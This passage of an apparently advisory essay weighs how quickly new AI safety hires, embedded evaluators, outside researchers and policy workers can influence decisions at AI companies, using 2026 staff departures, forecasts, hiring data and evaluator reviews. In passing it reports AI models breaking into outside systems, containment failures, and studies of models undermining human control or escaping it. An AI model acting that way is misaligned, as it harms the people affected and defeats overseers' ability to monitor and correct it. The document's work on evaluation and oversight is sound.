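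The third head, Scandinaro, came from Anthropic. Altman announced his appointment on February 3, 2026, and warned that things were about to move quite fast, according to VOI's *OpenAI Hires Former Anthropic Employee as Head of Preparedness*. In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team at the end of July, less than six months after the announcement. According to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI preparedness team*, OpenAI denies disbanding the team but doesn't dispute that senior staff in existing teams now look after particular subjects, such as biological or cyber risks. A spokesperson said they all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

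None of the three heads led the team for a full year. Outside hires at the bank Bidwell studied needed about two years to match insiders' performance ratings. At that rate, all three heads had lost or left the job well before they would have caught up. The turnover also affects junior staff, because someone who joined when the team began in October 2023 would have had to impress three heads in less than three years. About ten months passed between the second head's departure and the third's arrival.

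### The safety staff who left in 2024

Much longer tenure and greater seniority didn't guarantee influence at OpenAI either. Ilya Sutskever was a co-founder, the chief scientist and a board member. In November 2023 he helped vote out Altman, who was back as chief executive within days. Sutskever left the following May, as did Jan Leike, who had led the superalignment team with him. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products", according to a New York Times story that the NZ Herald republished in June 2024.

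Many of their colleagues followed. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports Kokotajlo's estimate that OpenAI had about 30 people working on AGI safety, and that only about 16 were left by August 2024. John Schulman, another co-founder, was among those who left. Kokotajlo described people "individually giving up" without coordinating. He couldn't speak for everyone's reasons, though, and some may have had better offers. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record.

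Kokotajlo's case shows how someone can get a hearing without gaining influence. He joined in 2022 to work on governance and forecast AI progress. The following year he told Altman that the company should "pivot to safety", which meant spending more on guarding against AI's risks and less on racing to improve its models. He says that Altman claimed to agree but nothing much changed. Kokotajlo could raise the company's priorities with its chief executive within two years of joining, but decision-making trust also requires the executive to act on the advice.

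He also doubted that OpenAI's formal safety reviews had much effect. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint board that was supposed to check new models for major risks before release, but Kokotajlo said it rarely slowed anything down. For example, he said Microsoft had tested an unreleased OpenAI model in India without the board's approval, and that the board did nothing after finding out. Microsoft denied that the test used any OpenAI model. If the board was as ineffective as Kokotajlo said, even a seat on it would have given a new hire little influence.

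The clearest company-wide change connected with Kokotajlo came after he quit in April 2024. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing their shares. Kokotajlo refused, although his shares were worth about $1.7 million and made up most of his wealth. After the news site Vox reported on the agreements, OpenAI said it would drop the requirement and release former employees from it. Kokotajlo told Goldman that he had probably made a positive difference inside the company and didn't regret joining, but should have left sooner.

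Some people who left OpenAI later contributed to safety work at a competitor. Leike and William Saunders, a research engineer who left OpenAI in February 2024, are among another 34 Anthropic employees whom Askell and colleagues thank for feedback on the constitution. Kokotajlo is one of the 16 outside commenters. Employees who change companies can bring their expertise and reputation with them, but not the trust they had earned from executives.

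### OpenAI's reorganisations in 2026

Two years later, OpenAI lost another group of senior safety staff. In February 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had moved the team's seven employees elsewhere. Joshua Achiam, who had led the team since Altman announced it in September 2024, became "chief futurist", a role he explained in a blog post described in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*. He resigned in July, four days before Gizmodo reported that Heidecke was leaving too.

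Heidecke had followed the slow route that many applicants imagine. According to Stan, he joined as a safety analyst in 2021 and succeeded Lilian Weng as head of safety systems in 2024. He took about three years to reach the job and held it for two. Agarwal also left in July (Axios, *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*, 2026), about fifteen months after Obsolete had described her as chair of the Safety Advisory Group. Chloé Bakalar, who became head of ethics in August 2025 according to Calcalist, left within a year. In October, David Robinson, who had led transparency work on the safety team, quit (Constantin, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, 2026) and argued in The Atlantic that AI companies should run like nuclear plants.

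These departures don't prove that OpenAI ignored each person's advice. The company said it was merging safety with research to give safety an earlier and more direct role in key decisions (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*). Axios attributed OpenAI's recent changes more to strategy than to the usual movement of AI talent between companies, and quoted a source who saw a long-overdue removal of weak leaders. But Axios was also writing about sales and operations executives, and it cited a Wired report that the reorganisation of the alignment teams was messy.

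Several of these people had already left OpenAI before its two pauses in August and September, which followed containment failures. Heidecke, Agarwal and Achiam may have spent years preparing the company to react this way, but it evidently didn't need them in their jobs to do it. This makes anyone's influence harder to judge from their position, since a company can make an important safety decision soon after the decision's strongest supporters have left.

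The vacancies they left benefited people who were already well placed and didn't obviously help newcomers. Stan reports that Mia Glaese, already a vice president, took charge of both research and safety, and that Jain became interim head of safety systems. By August 18, OpenAI was calling Jain its head of safety. Jain had previously led safety teams at the company.

### The staff letter of November 2023

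A large group of OpenAI employees once helped reverse a major decision within days. After the board removed Altman on November 17, 2023, staff signed a letter threatening to quit and join Microsoft unless the directors resigned and brought him back. News outlets reported that more than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed. Sutskever, who had voted for the removal, also signed. Altman returned within the week, and three directors who had focused on AGI safety lost their seats.

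Tenure hardly mattered, because the signature of someone hired the month before counted as much as that of someone hired in 2016. The signatories also didn't need the board's trust, because they could threaten to leave it with almost no company. Microsoft had offered them jobs, which made the threat credible. They also wanted the same thing as the chief executive, which made the letter much easier to organise and safer to sign.

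Safety staff would struggle to repeat this. Kokotajlo's 30 or so colleagues were about 4% of the workforce, so they would have needed hundreds of people from other teams to make a similar threat. The 14 who left did so separately over several months, and nobody had to choose between keeping them and releasing a product. A smaller group can sometimes get smaller concessions, as OpenAI staff did over the company's political activities. A new hire who wants to affect a major decision might therefore do better to persuade colleagues to act together than to seek an executive's attention. But organising against the chief executive's wishes would be far riskier than signing a letter in his support.

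### Reputation, vacancies and new specialisms

Seven of the nine people in the table gained a title or some influence within about a year. All seven already had relevant experience, and most were well known in their field. Three of them (Nanda, Candela and Scandinaro) filled vacancies. Mądry and Fish each took on a subject that nobody at their company had been covering full-time. Nanda's field was small and growing fast, which probably also helped him.

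Carlsmith and Karnofsky had neither a vacancy nor a new subject, so reputation can apparently be enough if the company already wants the work done. Heidecke is the only one of the nine who clearly started in a junior job and rose. His rise took three years and depended on Weng's position becoming free. This fits the idea that people without a reputation wait much longer, but one case is weak evidence for it.

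Kokotajlo's case is harder to explain. He had worked at a safety organisation, had an unusual specialism in forecasting AI, and got the chief executive to listen. The difference seems to be that he wanted the company to give up some of its speed, while Fish's programme, Carlsmith's text and Candela's framework each helped a company do something it had already decided to do. None of the seven quick cases includes a documented instance of the newcomer persuading a company to delay a release or stop a training run.

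Reputation, vacancies and new specialisms are also rather broad categories. Nearly everyone who gets a good job has some reputation, and most good jobs are either vacant or new. Testing the pattern properly would require knowing how many people with a reputation joined these companies and gained no influence. Bakalar may be one of them, since the public record shows her title and her departure but no decision she affected, though she may have had influence that was never made public.

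### The people missing from the record

The employees who appear in news stories and acknowledgement pages are not typical. Transformer wrote about Fish because nobody else had his job, and Fortune had an obvious reason to write about the president's husband. An unknown researcher who talks a manager out of a risky experiment will probably not appear in the news. Well-known people may therefore seem to gain influence faster partly because they are easier to notice.

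The number of hires who gained no influence is even harder to find. Anthropic's staff grew by about 4,360 between the end of 2024 and September 2026, and Karnofsky and Carlsmith are the only people in the table who joined in that period. Suppose 5% of the additional staff, or about 218 people, worked on safety. If only Karnofsky and Carlsmith gained influence, the success rate would be just under 1%. If another 20 gained similar influence without anyone reporting it, the rate would be about 10%. Someone deciding whether to take a job might choose differently at 1% than at 10%, but public information doesn't show which is closer to the true rate.

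Failures become public mainly when people leave and speak about them, as Kokotajlo, Leike and Robinson did. Someone who stays for six years, does useful research and never affects a major decision attracts no attention, and that may well be the most common outcome. The public record therefore probably makes careers in AI safety look more eventful than they usually are.

Credits and job titles are also only indirect evidence of influence. The constitution's acknowledgements list 34 employees who gave valued feedback, but don't show which comments changed the text. A lead author may have written down what executives had already agreed on, and someone lower on the list may have talked the executives out of a serious mistake. The heads of preparedness had authority over tests, but outsiders don't know how often Altman asked for their judgement or followed it when it was inconvenient.

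A fairer test would follow a group of people chosen before anyone knew how they would turn out. Nanda's 50 or so mentees come closest, but he had picked them himself, many never joined an AI company, and the few doing important work at one didn't necessarily influence its decisions. Kokotajlo's 30 colleagues were a defined group too, but he counted only how many stayed. An AI company could run a much better test by listing everyone it hired for safety work in a given year and asking its executives, two years later, whose advice had changed a decision. No company seems to have published anything like this.

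## Whether enough time remains

A new hire without a reputation probably needs two or three years to gain influence, judging by performance ratings at the bank Bidwell studied and the few careers on public record. It is hard to say whether that much time remains, because forecasters are predicting different events and one prominent group moved its dates about a year earlier between August and November 2026.

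### What the forecasts date

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, defines an Automated Coder as AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The bar for a Superhuman AI Researcher is higher, because a company would have to prefer it to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. "Top-expert-dominating AI" is the most capable of the three. It beats the best human experts at virtually every task and could automate all white-collar work. AI at that level would clearly be transformative, but an Automated Coder might not be.

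The group's latest forecasts, from November 10, are in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026). AI companies describe their own targets more loosely. OpenAI has predicted that it might fully automate AI research within 18 months. Sam Altman earlier set March 2028 as a goal for an automated AI researcher, though he said the company might miss it. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* traces that term to an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Redwood gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but wishes it were more precise and argues that it probably won't come true.

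| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Brendan Halstead, AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Automated Coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely during 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
| OpenAI | Full automation of AI research | Possible within 18 months |
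| Anthropic | "Powerful AI" | By early 2027 |

The AI Futures Project's forecasts all assume that nobody deliberately slows down. Its dates moved mainly because of a report by the evaluator METR. METR estimated that Anthropic is now making AI progress about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI causes perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI alone is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of that much acceleration by November was below 4% under even the most aggressive version of their model.

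They then projected the trend forward in several ways. Most of the simple projections put the Superhuman AI Researcher between July 2027 and the middle of 2028, and one version of their full model has a median of February 2027. Much of the evidence comes from one company, so the agreement between these projections offers limited reassurance. METR would not be surprised if Anthropic's true rate were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one, and at 1.3 much of the reason for the new dates would disappear. Lifland and colleagues say they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt that any would change the main conclusions.

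In a simple model from August, the forecast depends heavily on what AI companies' staff report about themselves. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making coding at these companies twice as fast, that the gain (the speed-up minus one) doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20. Growing the gain from 1 to 19 would take about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic employees suggested a doubling time nearer 3.5 months, which would move the date to November 2027. But employees may overestimate how much AI helps them. A METR study measured a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thought this figure was too low.

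Forecasts like these can change a lot in a few months. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, the group judged that events were moving at about 70–90% of the speed of its *AI 2027* scenario. By November, it thought AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had a similar experience with a narrower question. In January she guessed that by the end of 2026 the best model would succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. The record was then about five hours. A new model soon reached an estimated 12 hours, and by early March her forecast already felt much too conservative, as Cotra (2026) recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, though, with a range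 from about 5 to 66 hours.

Someone who waits for the forecasts to settle before choosing a job may use up much of the time they are asking about.

### A simple calculation

A new hire is in time to influence a decision if they have been hired and have gained the decision-makers' trust before it is made. Suppose, purely for illustration, that getting hired takes half a year and gaining trust takes another two years. Suppose also that companies will make the decisions that matter most for safety in one decisive period, which has the same chance p of arriving in any year. The chance that it has not arrived after 2.5 years is (1 − p)^2.5, which is about 57% if p is 20% and about 28% if p is 40%.

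Having enough time only helps new hires whom executives eventually trust. If we assume that 5% of new safety hires would eventually gain enough trust to affect a major decision, multiplying this by the chance of gaining it in time gives an overall chance of about 2.9% in the slower case and 1.4% in the faster one.

| Assumptions | Decisive period has a 20% chance each year | 40% chance each year |
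|---|---|---|
| Trust takes 2 years, 5% ever gain it | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| Trust takes 6 months | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| Trust takes 3 years | 2.3% | 0.8% |
| Only 1% ever gain trust | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| 10% ever gain trust | 5.7% | 2.8% |

Over these ranges, the answer depends most on the chance of ever gaining trust. Raising that chance from 1% to 10% multiplies the answer by ten, whereas halving the yearly chance of the decisive period only about doubles it. The public record is also too thin to distinguish a 1% success rate from a 10% one. An applicant who spends weeks comparing forecasts but only an hour assessing whether they could ever gain executives' trust is probably dividing their time badly.

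An earlier decisive period halves an unknown newcomer's chance of gaining influence but lowers a well-known person's only a little. If the well-known person is hired within three months, needs another six to gain trust, and has a 20% chance of gaining it, their overall chance is about 17% in the slower case and 14% in the faster one.

The yearly chances of 20% and 40% are fairly close to published forecasts, if the decisive period starts when AI reaches the forecast milestone. Halstead's 60% for an Automated Coder by January 2030 is equivalent to about 24% a year. The November forecast of 35–65% for top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 is equivalent to roughly 31–60% a year. Someone who needs 2.5 years would have a 39% chance of being in time at the lower rate and 10% at the higher. These calculations assume a constant risk, although the risk varies over time. If it is concentrated in 2027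 and the first half of 2028, someone who needs 2.5 years will probably be too late, but their chances improve considerably if the decisive period hasn't begun by mid-2028.

A deliberate slowdown would also help. If companies or governments halted frontier development for a year while the new hire kept building trust, only 1.5 of the 2.5 years would carry risk. The chance of gaining influence in time would rise from 57% to 72% in the slower case and from 28% to 46% in the faster one. Lifland and colleagues call for a pause, and OpenAI's two short pauses in 2026 show that a company can stop for a few weeks, but nobody has yet paused for close to a year.

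### Decisions that come in a series

The calculation treats the decisive period as a single date, but companies make their major decisions over time, so someone who arrives too late for one may be in time for the next. OpenAI made several in the summer and autumn of 2026 alone, including two pauses in training.

Rohin Shah told Wiblin in December 2025 that the first automated AI researchers will probably be expensive and inefficient, so that years rather than months will pass between their arrival and a full explosion in AI progress. He distinguishes AI that works as a tool, making human researchers more productive, from AI that works as a population of new researchers, which anyone with enough computers can copy. He thinks only the population could change the pattern of growth, and most progress so far has come from tools. For instance, chip designers went from drawing circuits by hand to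 using software, which was an enormous improvement but didn't set off explosive growth.

If Shah is right, the newcomer's odds look very different. If important decisions continue for two years after the first automated researcher appears, someone who needs 2.5 years to gain influence can still affect the last of them, provided that the first automated researcher is at least six months away. The chance of that is 89% if the yearly chance of one appearing is 20%, and 77% if it is 40%. If the decisions continue for only six months, the newcomer's chances of being in time fall to 64% and 36%. The length of the decisive period may therefore matter more than when it begins.

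Shah said this eleven months before the November forecast, and METR's estimate seems to count somewhat against him. But a company could make progress 1.7 times as fast using very good tools, so the estimate doesn't show that the population stage has begun. Lifland and colleagues give top-expert-dominating AI a substantial chance of arriving within about a year of the Superhuman AI Researcher, or even sooner. But forecasters who expect faster progress than Shah also allow for long gaps. When Halstead adjusted the group's August model, he allowed for a gap of a few months to many years between the Automated Coder and top-expert-dominating AI, although he noted that counting AI's help with making chips would make gaps above five years quite unlikely.

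Influencing late decisions may also achieve less than influencing early ones. By the time a newcomer has gained trust, the company will have chosen how to train its systems, which monitors to build and how much time to leave for testing, and some of those choices are hard to undo. If Kokotajlo is right that the group of decision makers shrinks, the last decisions will also be the hardest to influence. But trust comes gradually, and a researcher with a year's good work may already have some say in which monitor a training run uses, well before anyone would ask them whether to stop the run.

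Someone can choose a job without first settling which forecasts are right. It makes sense to plan the first year around the short forecasts, as long as that doesn't ruin the person's chances of having influence later. If those forecasts are right, only the first year or so will matter, and otherwise there will be time to change plans. A defined job in testing or monitoring meets this condition because the work is useful at once and earns some trust for later. Objecting loudly in the first month to everything the company does, on the assumption that there won't be time later, would be unwise unless the short forecasts were close to certain.

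### Junior hiring at Anthropic

The assumption that gaining trust takes two years is based on workplaces without AI agents. Agents may shorten that time, or make it harder to be hired at all. Some of the best evidence comes from *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, October 2026), Anthropic's study of its own staff. It found that junior people were making up a shrinking share of technical hires while AI agents took on more of the work. By August, agents that employees had launched ran for six hours for every hour employees worked.

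Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) quotes passages reporting that juniors fell from 27% of technical hires in early 2025 to 9% by the middle of 2026, and from 21% to 14% of all technical staff. The number of juniors hired may not have fallen as far, because Anthropic tripled in size over the previous year and was still increasing its technical hiring, though more slowly than hiring in departments such as sales. If technical hiring had also tripled, the number of juniors hired would not have changed, since 9% of 300 is the same as 27% of 100. If it had only doubled, the number would have fallen by a third.

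AI probably caused at least part of the fall. In an April survey, about a third of machine learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said they were hiring less because of AI, though managers may not know exactly why they hire whom they do. The company's fame and approaching stock market listing may also have attracted more experienced applicants, but that should have raised seniority in other departments too. A Korean summary of the full study, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), reports that the junior share barely changed in non-technical departments, where it was still about a quarter.

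The study gets the six-to-one figure by adding up the agents' running time in sessions that employees started, leaving out waits of more than 30 minutes, and dividing the total by 40 hours a week for each employee. Three agents running for an hour count as three hours, as 爱范儿's *看完Anthropic内部工作报告，真替应届生捏把汗* (2026) explains, so six times the hours doesn't mean six times the output. In the research departments, the ratio was 19 to one.

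To measure output, Wilmers and colleagues compared 192 engineers who adopted agents with 74 who didn't. An engineer counted as an adopter from the first month with at least five agent sessions. The comparison controlled for lasting differences between individuals and for changes that affected everyone in a given month. Engineers added much more code after adopting agents. The researchers also compared code that the same person committed to the same directory in the same month, with and without agents, and found no difference in how often it was later deleted or reversed. However, engineers chose when to adopt agents, and may have started just as they began a project that needed a lot of code.

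The findings about interviews matter more for a new safety hire. The researchers used an automated classifier to count the qualities that interviewers mentioned in their scorecards for thousands of people hired since 2024. Mentions of autonomy and judgement grew relative to mentions of technical expertise and implementation skills. A mention doesn't show how much a quality counted towards the decision, and scorecards for successful candidates can't show why others were rejected. However, most managers surveyed said AI had led them to hire for different skills, which is consistent with the change in the scorecards.

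Anthropic sells the agents it was studying, and it released charts and totals but no raw data. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) relays a Guardian story in which outside researchers questioned the motives behind the study and its framing shortly before Anthropic's expected stock listing. A company about to sell shares benefits if investors believe its product replaces junior engineers. But the study also contains the unflattering admission that none of Anthropic's measures to protect its workers addresses the slowdown in junior hiring. The figures cover technical departments as a whole, so safety teams may differ.

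### Fewer openings, more output for each person

Most obviously, the first step gets harder for people early in their careers. Engineers used to start with small, well-defined tasks. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, infers that managers now think agents can do these tasks but don't yet trust agents to exercise a senior engineer's judgement. The tasks also let newcomers show competence quickly, because colleagues can judge code much sooner than they can judge a choice of projects. If agents write the code, newcomers have to be trusted for their judgement almost from the start, with less easy work to prove it on.

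Experienced people may find it easier to get hired than before. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said in an interview quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI* that the company is hiring more people with extensive experience because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before". Hochstein adds that specialist knowledge matters less to Anthropic's hiring managers than it did. Someone who has spent fifteen years making difficult safety decisions in another industry, and knows only a little machine learning, might therefore have a better chance than in 2024. They would still compete with internal candidates, because Anthropic prioritizes moving existing staff into new roles.

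Once hired, a newcomer can do far more than their predecessors could. A researcher with a dozen agents might run the experiments for three projects in three months instead of a year. Neel Nanda told 80,000 Hours in September 2025 that AI also helps junior people get up to speed in a field much faster than they could four years earlier. He described the models of that time as pretty good at junior-level work and quite bad at expert work. This helps beginners learn, but it might also lead companies not to hire them.

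The extra output doesn't by itself earn a newcomer more trust, because everyone else at the company has the same agents. Code commits per engineer at Anthropic rose about fivefold in six months, so a newcomer who produces five times as much as engineers did before the rise is only average. Some evidence about a newcomer's judgement also arrives no faster than before. Agents can test a monitor in an afternoon, but a product team still needs months to find out whether it needed the monitor.

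Colleagues' attention may be the tightest limit. Wilmers and colleagues calculate that an engineer or researcher reading at 250 words a minute would need 424 hours to read one week's output from their own agents, and a week has only 168. People this busy are unlikely to study a long memo from someone they don't know, but they may be grateful for a colleague who can tell them which alarms are real. A safety hire who does this well could become useful to senior people quite soon. The median Anthropic employee also spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*). Hochstein reports the researchers' guess that engineers are doing more strategic work, which takes more conversation. A new hire can show judgement in those conversations if invited, but will otherwise find it harder to get colleagues' time between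 them.

In the earlier calculation, suppose that automation increases the time needed to be hired from six months to a year but cuts the time needed to gain trust from two years to one. The total falls from 2.5 years to two, which raises the chance of being in time from 57% to 64% if the decisive period has a 20% chance of arriving each year, and from 28% to 36% if it has a 40% chance. Neither gain would make up for halving the applicant's chance of getting an offer. Automation therefore probably does recent graduates more harm than good. Experienced applicants, whose chance of an offer may have gone up, could benefit from both that and the shorter total time.

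## Whether outsiders can gain influence sooner

Someone who would need two and a half years to gain influence inside an AI company might affect the same decisions sooner from outside. Until recently this looked unlikely, because outsiders often tested a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research (2026), in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, argues that the problem behind the Hugging Face breach arose much earlier in development, so such tests could not have caught it. Companies have since begun to let a few outsiders in earlier. These embedded assessors work for another organisation but examine safety inside the company, sometimes with access much like an employee's.

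### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a team from METR employee-like access. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. METR will publish its risk assessments. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can require some redactions but has no veto.

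Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains why the company shows evidence about its safety work to outsiders, who then publish their conclusions. Anthropic can't publish all of the evidence itself, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. The company says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. It also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

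OpenAI followed a month later with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo is sending six people for four months to study whether models try to undermine human control during training, testing and internal use. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls it essential that Apollo can publicly explain the limits on its work.

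Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, has published the most detailed terms. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce's staff get six weeks from early December with a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw reasoning and some of OpenAI's alignment tests. OpenAI approves each person Transluce sends, decides on requests for more access, and can ask Transluce to redact non-public information. Transluce takes no payment. It can't publish results about internal-only models, which may well be the most capable ones, but it can say which requests OpenAI refused and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions.

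Transluce says this is not employee-level access, which Sam Altman had promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than what he promised. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) argues that OpenAI picked good organisations but hasn't kept Altman's promise.

Even so, the pilot gives Transluce access that most new employees lack. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, the board committee that can review the company's release decisions, will get Transluce's complete, unredacted findings, and Transluce can take disagreements to it directly. A Transluce researcher who arrives in December might have findings in front of the committee early in 2027. Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed the same committee in a public letter after OpenAI had dismissed them.

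### What METR could say about Anthropic

METR's reviews are the best evidence of how freely an outsider can speak, since they include criticism that a first-year employee would be unlikely to publish. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment as of July. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

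Jurkovic and colleagues worked under older terms, which let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, which is encouraging, although the public might never hear of a review that a company blocked.

Anthropic was stricter in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, some of them awkward for the company, and the report led the AI Futures Project to move its forecasts. Anthropic had said in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) recounts that METR used figures from the private version of that report to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on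 one indicator. METR also judged, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the July models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

All this took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Few new hires could change what forecasters believe in that time.

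It is less clear that outsiders can change what the company does. Anthropic has apparently announced no change in response to the October review, but that review is less than two months old. Two earlier episodes are more informative. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low, although METR agreed with the conclusion based on other evidence. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report as the two had discussed, which would improve the report but not change a decision about a model.

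The second change happened before METR had found anything. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 records of model activity for cases in which Claude broke into outside systems, and had found three. While collecting records to share with METR in August, its staff noticed that the search had missed a set of records, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the company then widened the search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. Staff seem to look harder when they know somebody else will check, so assessors may have some influence just by asking for information.

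They have no authority, though. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it is too small and too close socially to Anthropic's staff, and has no power that Anthropic can't take back. METR acknowledges the social ties. Anthropic gave up its veto a month later, which answers part of the complaint. Still, nobody at METR can stop a release. Anthropic's chief executive had compared embedded assessors to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors have legal authority.

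### The auditors due by December 31

A government agreement may create more of these posts. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September. On December 3 they agreed that by the end of the month each would set up an internal team and bring in an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, and aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

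The accord is nonbinding (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026), and a company faces no penalty for missing a deadline (Faisal, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, 2026). Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what assessors can see or must report, and no settled way to fund them.

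A financial auditor can compare a company's books with accounting rules, but Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Until researchers develop them, auditors of AI companies will rely mostly on judgement, which the companies can dispute.

The December deadline may not produce many vacancies. OpenAI presents its existing pilot as fulfilling its commitments under the accord, so it might meet the deadline without bringing in anyone new. Longer-term prospects look better because Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years.

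### Getting outside research adopted

Most outside researchers will never work at an AI company. They can still invent a safeguard and hope that a company uses it, but they start at a disadvantage. 80,000 Hours says insiders may have advantages such as stronger models, more computing power and better information. Neel Nanda told 80,000 Hours that his team at Google DeepMind also knows which tests the Gemini teams care about, including some that aren't public.

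Nanda therefore doesn't think outsiders should try to convince the product team. An outsider's work only has to be good enough for the company's own safety team to think it worth finishing. It helps if the outsider has already thought about running costs, side effects and how many teams would have to agree.

He also thinks people write to the wrong person. Rohin Shah is too busy to help much, but someone who joined Nanda's team in the past year may have time to read the work and knows enough to pass it to Nanda if it looks promising. Redwood and METR do well, in his view, because they talk to company researchers throughout a project. An outsider could start these conversations in the first month. Recent hires also gain a little influence this way, since they help decide which outside ideas their managers see.

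A weakness of this route is that the idea has to win over a recent hire, then a team lead, then the engineers whose code it affects. The route also works much better for techniques than for major decisions. A company can adopt an outsider's monitor and still ignore that person's view on whether to pause training.

### Policy and technical governance

Joe Rogero, who advises against joining AI companies at all, thinks the most urgent and neglected work is in policy and technical governance, such as working out how governments could verify that companies are obeying a limit on training. He says many policymakers are sincerely worried in private, the American public largely supports regulation, and a crisis can change things quickly. He therefore thinks people should prepare concrete proposals now, so they are ready when someone in power wants one. He suggests working at places such as RAND,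 the government AI security institutes and his own employer. For people set on machine learning, he suggests METR, Apollo and Redwood, and he argues that anyone good enough for an AI company's research team can probably do good research elsewhere.

Policy is attractive mainly because a law could bind every company at once, and so ease the competitive pressure that stops even senior insiders from slowing their companies down.

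Events in 2026 give Rogero's view of crises some support. The accord came within months of the summer's containment failures, and anyone who had a workable idea for outside auditing ready was presumably useful. But the accord the companies signed was voluntary. Policymakers can also struggle to find out what is going on. Liam Byrne, who chairs a House of Commons committee, asked Anthropic for METR's full November report. Anthropic declined, so for now the committee can see less than six METR employees can. Byrne (2026) replied on December 4, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, asking for a confidential copy within a week.

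### Comparing the routes

| Route | Time to access | Power to act | Freedom to speak | What is lost if forecasts are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety job in a company | Some on arrival, more with trust | Can build safeguards and advise | Little in public | If AI comes sooner, trust arrives too late |
| Embedded assessor | Immediate once posted, but posts are scarce | Can report to the public and sometimes the board | Wide, apart from redactions | If AI comes later, the company may have ended the arrangement |
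| Outside researcher | Mostly public models | Needs a company's safety team to adopt the work | Nearly complete | If AI comes sooner, good techniques may go unused |
| Policy work | Usually very little | Could help bind all companies, if governments act | Depends on the employer | If AI comes sooner, laws may be too slow |

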